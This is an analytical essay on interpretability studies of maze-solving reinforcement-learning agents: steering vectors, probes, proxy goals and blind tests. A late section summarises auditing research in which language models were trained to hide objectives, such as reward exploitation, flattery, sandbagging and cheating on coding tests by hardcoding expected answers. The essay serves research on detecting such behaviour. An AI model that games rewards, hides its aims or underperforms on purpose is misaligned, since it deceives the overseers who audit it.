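The asymmetry may also arise partly because adding the vector imitates a path that could exist, while no maze corresponds to subtracting a path that was never there. The network's design may contribute too, since the next residual unit starts by replacing negative activations with zero. If the extra path mainly creates positive values, subtracting the vector mainly creates negative ones, which this step removes. Later layers still receive the negative values through the connection that bypasses the unit, so this can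 explain only part of the asymmetry. One reader suggested tracking how the outputs of the next few layers change as α moves gradually through zero, which would show where the asymmetry begins.

### Using one maze's vector in another

The vector from seed 0 also works in seed 2, where the mouse goes to the corner and ignores the cheese. In seed 28, it doesn't quite bring the mouse to the corner, and Turner describes its effect as an influence to go up and then right. The vector from seed 1 does nothing in its own 3×3 maze, but when he added it in seed 60, a larger maze, the mouse navigated competently to the middle.

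Turner wondered why the vector isn't specific to one maze, since he would have expected information about the goal of reaching the corner to be entangled with information about the walls. Another reader suggested that the vector might work as a switch that sets how much weight later layers give to different rules of thumb. Such a switch wouldn't need information about the walls, but it should raise the weight of the same rule in every maze. However, the seed 1 vector sends the mouse to the middle of the seed 60 maze instead of the top right.

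The mazes' positions in the image offer a simpler explanation. The game centres small mazes in the 25×25 grid, so the top-right square of a 3×3 maze is only one square right and one square up from the middle of the image. An extra path that starts there would change activations near the middle. In a large maze, the same activations correspond to squares near the centre, which is where the mouse went. The mazes for seeds 0 and 2 are the same size, so their top-right corners are in the same place in the image and the vector points to the correct spot in both. Similarly, the cheese vector transferred only when the cheese was in nearly the same place.

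This explanation depends on the extra path in seed 1 staying fairly close to the maze. If the path ran through the padding all the way to the corner of the image, the changed activations would extend much farther up and right, and something else would have to explain why the mouse stopped in the middle.

### Adding one vector and subtracting the other

Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector makes the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. Turner calls this "stunning" and describes the effects as roughly additive. In an appendix heading in the October paper, Mini and colleagues claim only that the vectors "sometimes" don't interfere destructively. They give an example but don't report how often the combination works.

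The result is less surprising given what each edit does. Subtracting the cheese vector produces roughly the activations for a maze without cheese, and adding the top-right vector produces roughly those for a maze with an extra path. If the cheese and the path are far apart, the two edits change different activations, so applying both produces roughly the activations for a maze with the path and no cheese, which the network can handle.

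If this is right, the vectors should combine worst when the cheese is near the path, because both edits would then change some of the same activations. Researchers could test this by sorting mazes by the distance between the cheese and the path. If the vectors interfere only at short distances, that would suggest they combine well because they affect different parts of the image, not because the network stores its motivations in a form that can be added together.

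A reader put the additivity claim more precisely. Let diff(s, t) be the change in the output of the later layers when the researchers add s times the cheese vector and t times the top-right vector. The claim is then

diff(s, t) = diff(s, 0) + diff(0, t)

The reader pointed out that the published results support this, at best, for negative s and positive t, and was surprised that the effects stop so abruptly at zero. Those signs also correspond to real changes in a maze, removing the cheese and opening a path. The equation could still fail for those signs, because later layers can respond to two changes together in a way they don't respond to either alone.

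### Motivation, open path or push

Mini and colleagues make Turner's label "motivational vector" more specific. They suggest that the network tracks the "priority" of going to the top-right corner and that the vector increases this priority. The main evidence is that the mouse navigates competently to the corner, even in seed 0. Turner has some doubts about the name. He thinks it's reasonable to say the vector makes the network want the corner more, at least in certain mazes, but he could imagine changing his mind.

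If the vector simply increased the priority of reaching the corner, subtracting it should make the mouse less interested in the corner, and the vector from a small maze should send the mouse to the corner of a large one. Neither happened, though the failed subtraction is the weaker objection because the probability of going to the corner was already low in many mazes.

Alternatively, the vector might change what the network perceives. One reader imagined a mouse that values being far up and far to the right, with a bonus of 10 for finding cheese. If x and y are its coordinates, its score is

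x + y + 10 × (1 if it finds the cheese, otherwise 0)

Such a mouse compares the cheese with the best square it can reach. Making it perceive a path to a square farther up and right gives it more to gain by going that way, without changing its values. This fits how Turner made the vector, because the two images differ only in the path. It would also explain why an isolated open square doesn't work, since the mouse couldn't get there. Another explanation for that failure is that a single square changes too few activations. Opening the whole path except for one blocking wall would help distinguish the two explanations.

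The open-path explanation also fits the layer the team edited, because the vector there is zero at positions too far from the extra path. The network would have to store any general priority in a patch of activations near the path. It could do this, but a patch that represents an open path is a simpler explanation. The mouse would still need some preference for places far up and right to respond to the open path, so the vector could be good evidence for that preference without being the preference itself.

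A third possibility is that the vector pushes the mouse up and to the right wherever it is. Seed 28 fits this best. In seed 22, too, the mouse's arrows change mostly toward up and right. The network also has late channels that signal directions. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* lists ten that together cover all four directions, but checks only the "up" and "right" ones in random mazes. In the up channel, high values occur only around the mouse. The top-right vector stays in the same place while the mouse moves, so later layers would have to carry its effect from the patch near the path to the mouse. Seed 60 is also hard to explain this way, because a mouse pushed up and right should have gone past the middle if the corridors allowed it.

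The open-path explanation therefore fits the published cases best, but it relies heavily on a single transfer from a tiny maze. Researchers could test it directly by repeating Turner's construction at the other corners. At the bottom right, for example, they could open a path of the same length, subtract the original activations, and add the resulting vector. If the mouse then goes to the bottom right, the method works for open paths in general and the name "top-right motivation" is misleading. If only the top-right version works, the network must treat that corner differently. They would need to compare the result with the mouse's response to real cheese at the bottom right, which it often ignores.

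Neither Turner's post nor the October paper reports such a control. An easier test would shift the values of the existing seed 0 vector a few positions down the 16×16 grid. If the vector signals a path at a particular place, the mouse's destination should also move down, but if it increases a priority, the destination should stay at the corner. A general push should also keep the same direction after the shift.

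### What the failures do to the evidence

Of the team's main findings, this one depends most on knowing about the corner beforehand. Unlike removing the cheese, opening a path at the extreme top right is an odd thing to try first unless you already suspect that the mouse tends to go there. Thiergart had explicitly searched for a top-right vector, and Grietzer was watching how often the mouse went to the top right. Turner's successful attempt also relied on observing what made the mouse go there more often, and it used the activations only after the team knew both things.

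Turner's "first try" was the first test of this idea. He doesn't say which vectors he looked for in January, how many he tried, how he made them or how he decided that they had failed. Thiergart's search gets only a brief mention in the acknowledgements. These failures cast little doubt on the result in seed 0, where the edit visibly changes the mouse's destination, but they cast more on the claim that subtracting activations dependably finds vectors that control a network's goals. If each attempt had a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, ten attempts would produce at least one success 65% of the time. Two successes are therefore much weaker evidence that the method is dependable if they took twenty attempts than if they took four.

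Early in the project, Turner gave the method a 50% chance of working in agents trained on Atari games. On 4 March he lowered this to 30% because a few other vectors hadn't worked in the maze. For the same reason, he lowered his estimate of the chance that the method could quickly change what drives a language model's behaviour, from 60% to 35%. On 9 March he raised the Atari estimate to 80% and the language-model estimate to 65%, citing additional results and, for language models, related work. In the post on the top-right vector, Turner says he has now shared the evidence he had when he wrote the language-model numbers, so those results probably included the top-right vector.

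A third forecast shows that Turner had noticed how much position matters. Earlier researchers had edited an agent in another Procgen game to blind it to objects such as a buzzsaw, and Turner gave a 70% chance that his method would do at least as well. He lowered this to 40% when he realised that the buzzsaw moves around the image.

Converting his probabilities to odds shows how heavily he weighed the failures and the later results. For language models, the failures cut his odds to about a third, and the later results multiplied them by about 3.5. For Atari agents, the failures cut his odds by a little more than half, and the later results multiplied them by about nine. The ninefold increase seems large if it rested mainly on the top-right vector, since he found that vector after several failures and with help from a clue about this particular maze. But he doesn't say how much each result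 contributed.

Recording the failures was useful, because otherwise readers would see only two vectors and two successes. A list of the failed contrast pairs would have been even more useful. If Thiergart had compared mazes of different sizes, for example, her failure would be evidence about whether the network represents the corner at this layer, but if she had compared a mouse near the corner with one far from it, the failure might show only that the mouse's position had obscured the signal.

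## Repeating the work on other networks and by other people

Most of the team's results come from one network, and the researchers already knew how that network behaved when they interpreted the results. Langosco and colleagues had trained fourteen other networks with the same design, so Turner could make a prediction about networks he hadn't looked at. Later, several people outside the team studied the maze networks or a similar agent.

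### Turner's prediction about the other fourteen

Turner avoided looking at results from the other n×n networks so that he could test his predictions on them later. He recorded an 80% probability that the cheese vector would "visibly, obviously work" on at least seven of the fourteen. He meant that in mazes where the mouse normally goes to the cheese, subtracting the vector should leave far fewer arrows pointing toward the cheese.

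It worked on twelve of the fourteen networks, and Turner said he had been a bit too pessimistic. The other two had the smallest training regions. The 1×1 network, which was trained with the cheese always on the top-right square, never detours to reach cheese elsewhere. It meets Turner's definition only because it has no cheese-seeking to reduce.

The 2×2 network rarely moves towards cheese, and Turner calls its result somewhat ambiguous. In the maze he shows, subtraction changes only the arrow on the top-right square. The cheese is one square to the left of that, inside the region where this network found cheese in training.

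The result for the 14×14 network was also less clear. The mouse normally heads for the cheese from across the maze, but after subtraction it weakly avoids the cheese. Turner suggests that a smaller coefficient might work better. But a mouse that can't detect the cheese may also move away from it on its way somewhere else, so comparing these arrows with the arrows for the same maze without cheese would help.

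The prediction was a fair test of Turner's forecasting, but twelve successes are weaker evidence than they appear. In large mazes, subtracting the vector often has the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image, because of the architecture all fifteen networks share. The method should therefore work in large mazes on almost any network of this design that seeks cheese. Someone who had noticed this could have given a probability well above 80%.

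The blinding was also limited. Turner knew how each network was trained, and Langosco and colleagues had published a plot of reward against the size of the cheese region, so he probably knew roughly how often each network reached the cheese. He also judged the results himself, knowing which arrows came from the edited network. The limited blinding matters little when an effect is obvious, but it could affect a doubtful case like the 2×2 network.

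Turner concluded that "the model we happened to choose is not special". For the cheese vector this seems right. He reports that anyone can load a different network into the team's notebook, rerun it, and find that basically all the commentary still holds, except for the 1×1 network. (Some of the charts load saved data from the 5×5 network, so they stay the same whichever network the reader chooses.)

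The commentary holds partly because all fifteen networks were trained with cheese in the same corner. If one had been trained with cheese at the bottom right, the remarks about cheese might still have been correct, but those about the top right would probably have been wrong. So although Turner was blinded, he did not have to identify an unknown goal. He reports no test of the top-right vector on the other networks, so the evidence for that finding still comes only from the 5×5 network.

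### Regressions on thirteen networks

Mini and colleagues fitted their three-feature regression, which uses distances in the maze to predict whether the mouse reaches the cheese, to every network from 3×3 to 15×15. They left out the two smaller networks because neither pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region.

| Distance | Range of coefficients | Negative | Zero | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
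| Straight line from cheese to top-right square | −2.286 to −1.212 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Path from decision square to cheese | −1.606 to −0.276 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | −0.745 to +0.150 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The coefficients for two of the three distances keep the same sign across all the networks. The coefficient for the third, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, is zero for the 3×3, 11×11 and 12×12 networks, positive for the 14×14, and only slightly negative for the 10×10 and 13×13 (−0.040 and −0.045).

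The 5×5 network shows roughly how much these coefficients can vary by chance. Each regression here uses only about 550 mazes, roughly a tenth as many as the main analysis. The 5×5 network's coefficients were −0.577 for path distance and −0.516 for straight-line distance in the main analysis, but are −0.348 and −0.745 in the smaller sample. Both pairs add up to −1.093, so the regression seems to have measured the combined effect consistently but divided it differently between two closely correlated features. Because each coefficient shifted by about 0.23 in the same network, it is hard to conclude much from values of +0.150 or −0.112 in another.

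The corner coefficient is more surprising because it is larger in magnitude for the 15×15 network (−1.726) than for the 5×5 network (−1.278), even though training with cheese over a wider area might be expected to make the corner matter less. The coefficient measures how sharply success falls as the cheese gets farther from the corner, so a network that fails only when the cheese is very far away can have a large one. The 15×15 network's larger coefficient therefore doesn't mean that it goes to the corner more often.

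The choice of mazes may also have inflated the regression coefficient. Mini and colleagues describe discarding mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 region for every network, not just the one trained on that region. The 15×15 network had learned to find cheese in an area nine times as large, which covers a third of the remaining squares in a 25×25 maze and all of them in mazes of up to 15×15. If the network nearly always finds cheese inside that area and often fails outside it, the coefficient will be large and negative even if the mouse is not attracted to the corner and is just bad at finding cheese in unfamiliar places.

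The regressions show that thirteen networks are less likely to get the cheese when it is far from the corner, which is a useful check on the 5×5 result. They don't test other descriptions of what the mouse is doing, because the team reused the features it had selected for the 5×5 network.

Each pretrained network also comes from a single training run, as far as the published descriptions show, so the effect of the region's size is hard to separate from chance differences between runs. Ulisse Mini trained new networks with the same architecture, and Turner reported in a forum comment that they behaved similarly. This makes it less likely that the corner-seeking arose by chance in the original runs.

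### An empty maze

The researchers behind the three later studies of these networks all knew about the corner beforehand, because they had read the earlier work. They also relied on the team's tools or advice. Other research on mazes addresses different questions. For instance, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) looked for internal representations of the maze's structure in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

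*Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a project from an AI safety course, took the corner goal from Turner's team but used it to make a prediction that could turn out false. The author gave the network a 15×15 maze with no inner walls and no cheese. With no walls in the way, the arrows should lead to the top-right corner from every square if the mouse has a clear goal of reaching it.

The arrows did so only near the edges and corners of the maze, and showed no distinct direction in the middle. The author says that this contradicted the expectation, but later describes the mouse as having "a general orientation towards the upper-right corner". The author kept this description even though the experiment meant to test it had not supported it, much as Turner's team at first kept it after seeing the mouse stop halfway up the right-hand side.

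One can defend the description by pointing out that an empty maze is nothing like the training mazes. In an ordinary maze the mouse is always close to walls, and the network may need them to choose a direction. The author lists this as a limitation. For the same reason, we would have learned little about ordinary mazes if the arrows in the empty maze had pointed to the corner, as the author had hoped.

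The author then put cheese in each of the four corners and near the centre. Each time, the cheese changed the arrows near it but had little effect on distant squares. These results can't support Turner's claim that straight-line distance to the cheese matters even after allowing for path distance, although the author takes them to. Without walls, the shortest path is never more than about 1.4 times the straight-line distance, so a mouse that responded only to path distance would behave in much the same way.

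### What the probes found

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* also used linear probes, the simple formulas that Turner had asked forecasters about. The author fitted them to activations from many layers, recorded with the mouse and cheese in every possible position in the empty maze. Some probes used only the few activations most closely related to the answer.

At most layers, a probe could detect with perfect accuracy whether there was cheese in the maze. This took more than 100 activations after the first residual unit and more than 50 after the second, but only one at the layer that Turner's team had studied. The author had expected later layers to lose information about cheese that was far from the mouse, but reports that this was wrong, and accuracy was still 90% at the policy output.

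The single activation is less remarkable than it sounds, because each activation at that layer can respond to an area of the image roughly 15 squares across. An activation near the centre could just about cover a whole 15×15 maze, but no single activation could cover a 25×25 one.

A second set of probes estimated the straight-line distance between mouse and cheese. Probes on early layers did badly no matter how many activations they could use. At the layer Turner's team studied, a probe with 10,000 activations reached an R² of 0.98, accounting for 98% of the variation in distance. This is the closest published result to the ungraded forecast about whether probes could find the cheese's coordinates. It suggests that they probably could, though distance from the mouse is a different quantity and the maze had no walls.

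A third experiment helps explain the cheese vector. The author fixed the cheese at the bottom left, moved the mouse away from it along the diagonal, and measured how much the cheese changed each layer's activations. In the layers up to the one Turner's team edited, the change hardly depended on the mouse's position. That fits the view that subtracting the vector is nearly the same as deleting the cheese. In the last of the three blocks, and especially in the fully connected layer after it, the change was much larger when the mouse was close to the cheese, and it faded once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally.

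The author suggests that this fully connected layer encodes the value of being near cheese. That may be right, but the layer also feeds the policy output, so a large change in its activations could equally reflect a different choice of move. The author did not edit the activations to test between these explanations, and says that the results are only correlations.

### Channels that point to the corner

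*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* came from a training programme for safety researchers. From the beginning, its author wanted to understand why the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. The author also says the team's software made the project possible.

The main finding about channel 121, whose high values mean roughly "go up", holds almost exactly for channel 73 and "go right". At decision squares where channel 73 was high and the cheese was outside the 5×5 region, the mouse went right 98% of the time. Going right led to the corner in 65% of cases and to the cheese in 33%. This is a good check because the author used the same threshold for both channels. The results were so similar that the author checked the code for a mistake three times.

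With the cheese at the bottom right, switching off channel 121 let the mouse find cheese it had previously missed in 15.7% of mazes, and made it miss cheese it had previously found in 3.5%. The mouse missed the cheese both with and without the edit in 42.2% of mazes, so most of the failures have some other cause as well.

The author used 15×15 mazes for this test because the mouse almost never reached cheese at the bottom right of 25×25 mazes. That fits one outsider's forecast that the mouse would usually fail to reach cheese in the far corners of very large mazes.

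The author also writes that the mouse gets stuck in an unexpected part of the maze "although very rarely". If so, the mazes that Turner's team at first dismissed may really be uncommon. But the author gives no count, and someone looking for trips to the cheese and the corner could underestimate how often the mouse does something else.

According to a footnote, the corner-seeking may be left over from early training. The network may first have learned to go to the corner, then started learning to go to the cheese, and stopped changing once it reached the cheese every time, before it had fully lost the old habit. Researchers could test this guess with copies of a network saved at different points in training. If it is right, early copies should ignore cheese on the way to the corner, and only later copies should turn aside for it.

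### Saliency maps and clusters

In 2024, Trim and Grayston studied a network from the same collection but don't say which one. They had read the earlier papers, and they write that they expected a preference for the top-right corner because of how the network was trained. Their abstract still lists the movement towards the corner as a significant observation.

The researchers did test some alternative descriptions. In a maze without cheese, the mouse moved up with a probability of over 80%, and they asked whether it was heading for the corner or had just learned to go up. They then built a maze where the path to the corner began with a step left, and the mouse went left with a probability of 96%. This is one of the few direct tests of a rival description on these networks. The result counts against a simple habit of going up, although it comes from only one maze.

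They also wondered whether the corner was a stopping point on the way to the cheese. If so, a mouse already in the corner should turn towards the cheese. When they put the mouse there with the cheese at the bottom left, it moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%. This is evidence against the idea, but it also fits poorly with a simple desire to be in the corner, since the mouse was more likely than not to leave. A network trained on a region larger than one square might have learned to search nearby when it found no cheese in the corner, which is one reason the choice of network matters.

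Their saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most affect the output, add little. In one maze with cheese at the bottom left, the map highlighted a broad area at the top right and only faintly highlighted the cheese. For another maze, they describe the activation near the cheese as high, then as minimal a few sentences later.

Prior knowledge seems to have shaped how they explained finding no channel that responded only to the cheese. Their first explanation was that goal misgeneralization had led the network to ignore the cheese. They add that this seems to support the earlier work on channel 55, which does follow the cheese. If both the presence and the absence of such a channel fit the earlier account, neither is evidence for it. The explanation could be right for the 1×1 network, but the 5×5 network clearly uses information about the cheese.

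Their most open-ended method grouped positions in a layer that had similar values across all channels, without starting from the cheese or the corner. They then looked at where each group appeared in the maze. In the first layer, the groups corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners of walls. They had found nothing in this layer that picked out the mouse or the cheese when they inspected the channels one at a time by eye.

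The maze's outer edges and corners also had their own groups. A later layer could use these groups to locate the top right, but Trim and Grayston didn't trace whether the network does so, and they warn that the groups may be a side effect of how convolutions treat the border.

At the layer with channel 55, the method largely stopped working. One algorithm put most positions into a single group and each of the others in its own group. Trim and Grayston could suggest only that the mouse seemed to affect a growing share of the positions. Turner's team had found its eleven cheese-tracking channels in the same type of layer by moving the cheese. The two results come from different methods and perhaps different networks, but they suggest that the layer is much easier to interpret for someone who already has an object in mind.

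### An agent with several targets

The later study of an agent trained on Heist had no corner proxy to find. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach the gem. A master's student wrote the study, building on the work on cheese-tracking channels, and wanted to know how a network chooses between several targets.

In a maze with four arms, no locks and one object in each arm, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it unexpectedly collected the blue key first 93% of the time. Levels with a blue key had always required the agent to collect it, so this looks like a proxy goal, and the study doesn't describe anyone planting it on purpose. However, the author discovered it by watching which object the agent picked up, and looked for the mechanism afterwards.

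The mechanism differed from the one in the maze network. The author ran the agent along the same corridor four times, each time with a different object at the end, and compared the average activation of each channel. The channels' activations rose and fell together, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in the last two convolutional layers. Their level differed for each object. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last of these layers made the agent go for the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key, but only 52% of the time.

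The author then followed the channels through whole episodes and found that their averages jumped whenever the agent collected something. One channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Its strongly negative values, which mark the areas still to be visited, moved towards zero as the agent collected each object. The author calls this spatial gating.

The author tested this by setting the activations to zero in three of the four arms. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, whichever object was there. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep it out of an arm. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, so these results are stronger evidence about how the network works than results from edits that require extreme values.

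The author also trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features in the hope that each will have one clear meaning. The author expected each object to have its own features, but found the same sharing as before. In this case, knowing about the cheese-tracking channels did not stop the author from finding something else, partly because following averages over an episode doesn't require guessing which channel belongs to which object.

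Someone could try the same approach on the 5×5 maze network by recording every channel as the mouse walks to the corner in mazes without cheese and looking for regions whose values change when it arrives. Setting such a region to zero should make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. None of the studies of the maze network reports trying this.

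## Whether the corner could have been found without being told

Someone could learn that the 5×5 network tends to head for the top-right corner by reading how it was trained, by watching it in mazes, or by studying its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and activations. Only the last method would show that researchers can find an unsuspected goal by studying a network's internals. The training description and the behaviour of this network are together enough to identify the corner, and every published study of its internals began with at least one of them.

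### What the training and the behaviour give away

The outsiders who made public predictions expected the network to tend towards the top right, mostly because of how it had been trained. Langosco and colleagues explain why such reasoning works. They expect goal misgeneralization when training is varied enough to teach robust skills and some proxy correlates with reward during training but not afterwards. The agent is more likely to learn the proxy if it is simpler than the intended goal or is satisfied more often.

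But a description of an agent's training only suggests goals the agent might have learned. In CoinRun, the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level generally ignored it when it was somewhere else. *coinrun videos*, a page of recordings from a separate demonstration, includes an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the right-hand 20% of the level, and this agent goes to the coin wherever it is. The 5×5 region also spans 20% of the width and height of the largest mazes, yet the maze network still learned to seek the corner. Anyone who predicted the same behavior from these two descriptions would have been wrong about one of the agents.

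An observer could learn much of what the description leaves open by watching the agent, for example by deleting the cheese from a few dozen mazes and recording where the mouse ends up. Mini and colleagues published a similar result, a map of how strongly the unedited policy favours the path to each square. The scores are higher near the route from the bottom left to the top right. Making this map requires only the network's action probabilities.

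The observer must be able to move or delete the cheese, because the training mazes barely separate the two goals. She would also need extra tests to distinguish "go to the corner" from "go up and right". In one such test, Trim and Grayston made the route to the corner begin with a step left, and this test too relied on the mouse's choices.

### Why the internals are hard to isolate

Nobody has reported a search for channels that track the corner, and Turner found the top-right vector by following up an observation about the mouse's behaviour. Even for the fourteen related networks whose results he avoided looking at, he knew where the cheese had been during training.

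Access to a network's internals normally includes access to its behaviour, because anyone who has all the weights can run the network on any maze and read off its next move. Testing whether corner-seeking could be found from the internals alone would therefore require hiding the outputs.

An investigator without the outputs could still examine, for example, the fully connected layer after the convolutions, which has separate weights for every position in the grid. A preference for one region could show up as a difference between the weights for the four corners. This wouldn't prove that the mouse goes to that region, but it would suggest the corner to someone who didn't already know about it.

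### The earlier analysis of CoinRun

CoinRun is close to a natural experiment. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues examined the inside of a CoinRun agent the year before Langosco's team released its result, so they couldn't have learned the answer from it.

Their main tool for attribution was integrated gradients, which Mini later used on the cheese-tracking channels. They applied it to the agent's value estimate, roughly the probability that it will finish the level. The method scales one layer's activations up from zero to their actual values in ten steps and measures at each step how sensitive the estimate is to each activation. The credit for an activation is then

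credit = activation × average sensitivity

If an activation of 2 has an average sensitivity of 0.01, it accounts for 0.02, or two percentage points, of the estimate. The researchers then combined the channels into a few features and labelled each by looking at the images that activated it most.

One feature responded strongly to coins and usually raised the estimate. At one point, a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall activated this feature, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one step. A reader would reasonably have concluded that the agent valued coins.

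Hilton and colleagues never named the end of the level as a goal. They came closest when explaining why some features had credit of the wrong sign. They pointed out that features can be correlated, with "both coins and long walls appearing at the end of every level". In their example, the estimate should rise by two points when the end comes into view. The network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. The table shows what each version would do if someone separated the coin from the wall, and includes a third version that ignores the coin.

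| How the network reaches +2 | Coin and wall together | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for each | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Three for the coin, minus one for the wall | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Everything for the wall | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three versions fit the training levels equally well. Langosco and colleagues later compared their own agent's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference, which matches the last row. They also tried a simpler attribution method. From the attribution maps alone, they could say only that the end wall seemed more important than the coin, which might still matter somewhat. So attribution was inconclusive even for people who knew what to look for, and they needed the comparison with the coin removed to settle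 the question.

Even someone who read the value estimate perfectly would have been slightly wrong about the policy. When Langosco's team let the agent run through the end wall, its value estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but its actions followed something more like "move right".

### Whether the CoinRun comparison is fair

The two CoinRun agents were alike in most ways that matter. Both teams used PPO to train networks without memory on 64×64 images, and always put the coin at the end of the level. Hilton and colleagues trained for about 2 billion steps, ten times as many as Langosco's team, and used freshly generated levels instead of a fixed set. The extra training would not have taught the agent to tell the coin from the end of the level, because the two always appeared together. Hilton's network also had only five convolutional layers and no residual connections, changes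 intended to make it easier to interpret, which if anything should have made a proxy easier to find.

A direct test is stronger evidence than these similarities. Members of Langosco's team took the model that Hilton's team had published and ran it in levels where the coin had been moved. Like their own agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, unless it bumped into the coin by accident. The levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the squares that show the agent's speed, so the moved coin was not the only unfamiliar thing in the images. But the model still navigated competently, so confusion is unlikely to be why it ignored the coin.

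Hilton and colleagues carefully analyzed the agent's internals and described a coin detector, but they did not report the proxy, and the agent turned out to run past coins. This counts against the idea that a proxy will be obvious to anyone who looks inside. It is weaker evidence that researchers couldn't have found it, because Hilton and colleagues weren't looking for one. They wanted to explain the agent's rare failures, find errors in its value estimates and blind it to particular hazards, all in ordinary levels. Their remark about walls now looks close to identifying the proxy, but we notice it because we know what was discovered later.

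*200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems for interpretability researchers, includes the question of whether someone could build on Hilton's techniques to predict the CoinRun failure. Success would be useful, but anyone who tries this after reading the problem already knows what the failure is.

### Blind tests on language models

Researchers have run properly blind tests on language models. For the "auditing game" in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its reward signal and conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without being told its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

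This is good evidence that people can identify a hidden objective without being told what it is. But the number of successful teams doesn't show how much their success depended on access to the model's internals. Two of the techniques in the study need no access to activations. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other has it continue plain text outside the chat format. Either can bring out knowledge that the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. In another game that year, access to behaviour alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

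Sheshadri and colleagues made this kind of test repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers did 16 runs for every combination of model and tool.

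With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best behavioural tool, in which a second language model wrote many varied texts for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or edit activations helped much less. They worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On those models, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best behavioural tool reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, these tools slightly lowered the agent's average success rate.

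The agent could chat in every condition, so these scores measure what internals add to a conversation. They don't show how well the agent would have done with internals alone. Ten guesses are also generous. An agent that listed ten common faults without asking anything would probably be right about some of the models, and it would help to know how often.

Two of the cases show how hard it can be to come up with the right hypothesis. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which picked out features related to regulation and led the agent to ask about it. Two behavioural tools did better still, at 15 of 16. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected.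 The autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with coming up with the right one, which Turner's team never had to do for the corner.

Language models also differ from the maze network in ways that make blind identification easier. An investigator can question a language model, and its features often correspond to topics that already have names. The maze network outputs only moves and a value estimate, so the investigator has to come up with every description herself. Sheshadri and colleagues also added each behaviour to a finished model through brief extra training, which may leave unusually clear traces, whereas the maze network learned about the corner at the same time as everything else.

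The maze is easier in one respect because nobody trained the mouse to hide its goal, and a few runs without cheese strongly suggest that it seeks the corner.

### An illustrative blind test for maze networks

As an illustration, suppose an organiser trains ten networks. For each one, she picks one of the four corners at random, with equal chances, and always puts the cheese in the 5×5 region there. She also has to start the mouse on a random square instead of always at the bottom left. Otherwise, a network trained with cheese in the bottom left would face a much easier task, and that difference might reveal which corner she picked.

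She withholds the training mazes and recruits two groups who don't know which corner belongs to which network. The internals group receives weights and recorded activations, but no action probabilities or value estimates. She leaves out the final layers that produce these outputs so that the group can't run the policy. The recordings come from mazes with cheese in random places or with none, because recordings from the training mazes would show where the cheese had been. The behaviour group can place cheese anywhere or remove it, and can watch the mouse, but sees no activations. Each group names one corner per network.

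A group that is only guessing has a 1 in 4 chance with each network. The probability of exactly k correct answers out of ten is

P(k) = C(10, k) × (1/4)^k × (3/4)^(10−k)

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k networks the group gets right. The chance of getting exactly seven right by guessing is 120 × (1/4)^7 × (3/4)^3, or about 0.31%. Eight, nine and ten add another 0.04%, so the chance of seven or more is about 0.35%. The chance of six or more is about 2%. These figures hold even for a group that always answers "top right", because the organiser drew each corner independently. But they apply to a single group, and if ten groups guessed independently, the chance that the best of them got seven or more right would be about 3.5%.

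If the internals group got seven of the ten right, that would be strong evidence that the activations or weights contain information about the corner and that people can extract it without being told the answer. It would still be a poor result if the behaviour group got all ten, which seems likely, since removing the cheese and watching the network for an afternoon might be enough. The behaviour group is therefore a harder baseline to beat than chance. An investigator who wants to know a network's goal has little reason to study 32,768 activations if she can learn more from a few videos.

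The organiser could make the comparison more informative by limiting how many runs the behaviour group watches. She might allow one run per network, then two, then five, and record how many the group needs to match the internals group. If two runs were enough, studying internals would add little in mazes. It could still be valuable for a system whose proxy appears only in rare situations that nobody can easily stage, but the organiser would have to test that with networks whose proxies are hard to trigger.

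Giving both groups four answers to choose from is a more serious weakness, because it reveals that every network has a goal and that the goal is a corner. An investigator could build one contrast pair for each corner and pick the corner whose pair gave the strongest response. She would be using the internals to sort networks into categories that someone else had supplied. That takes skill, but it leaves out the step of coming up with the categories, which is where Sheshadri's agent failed on the cheating model.

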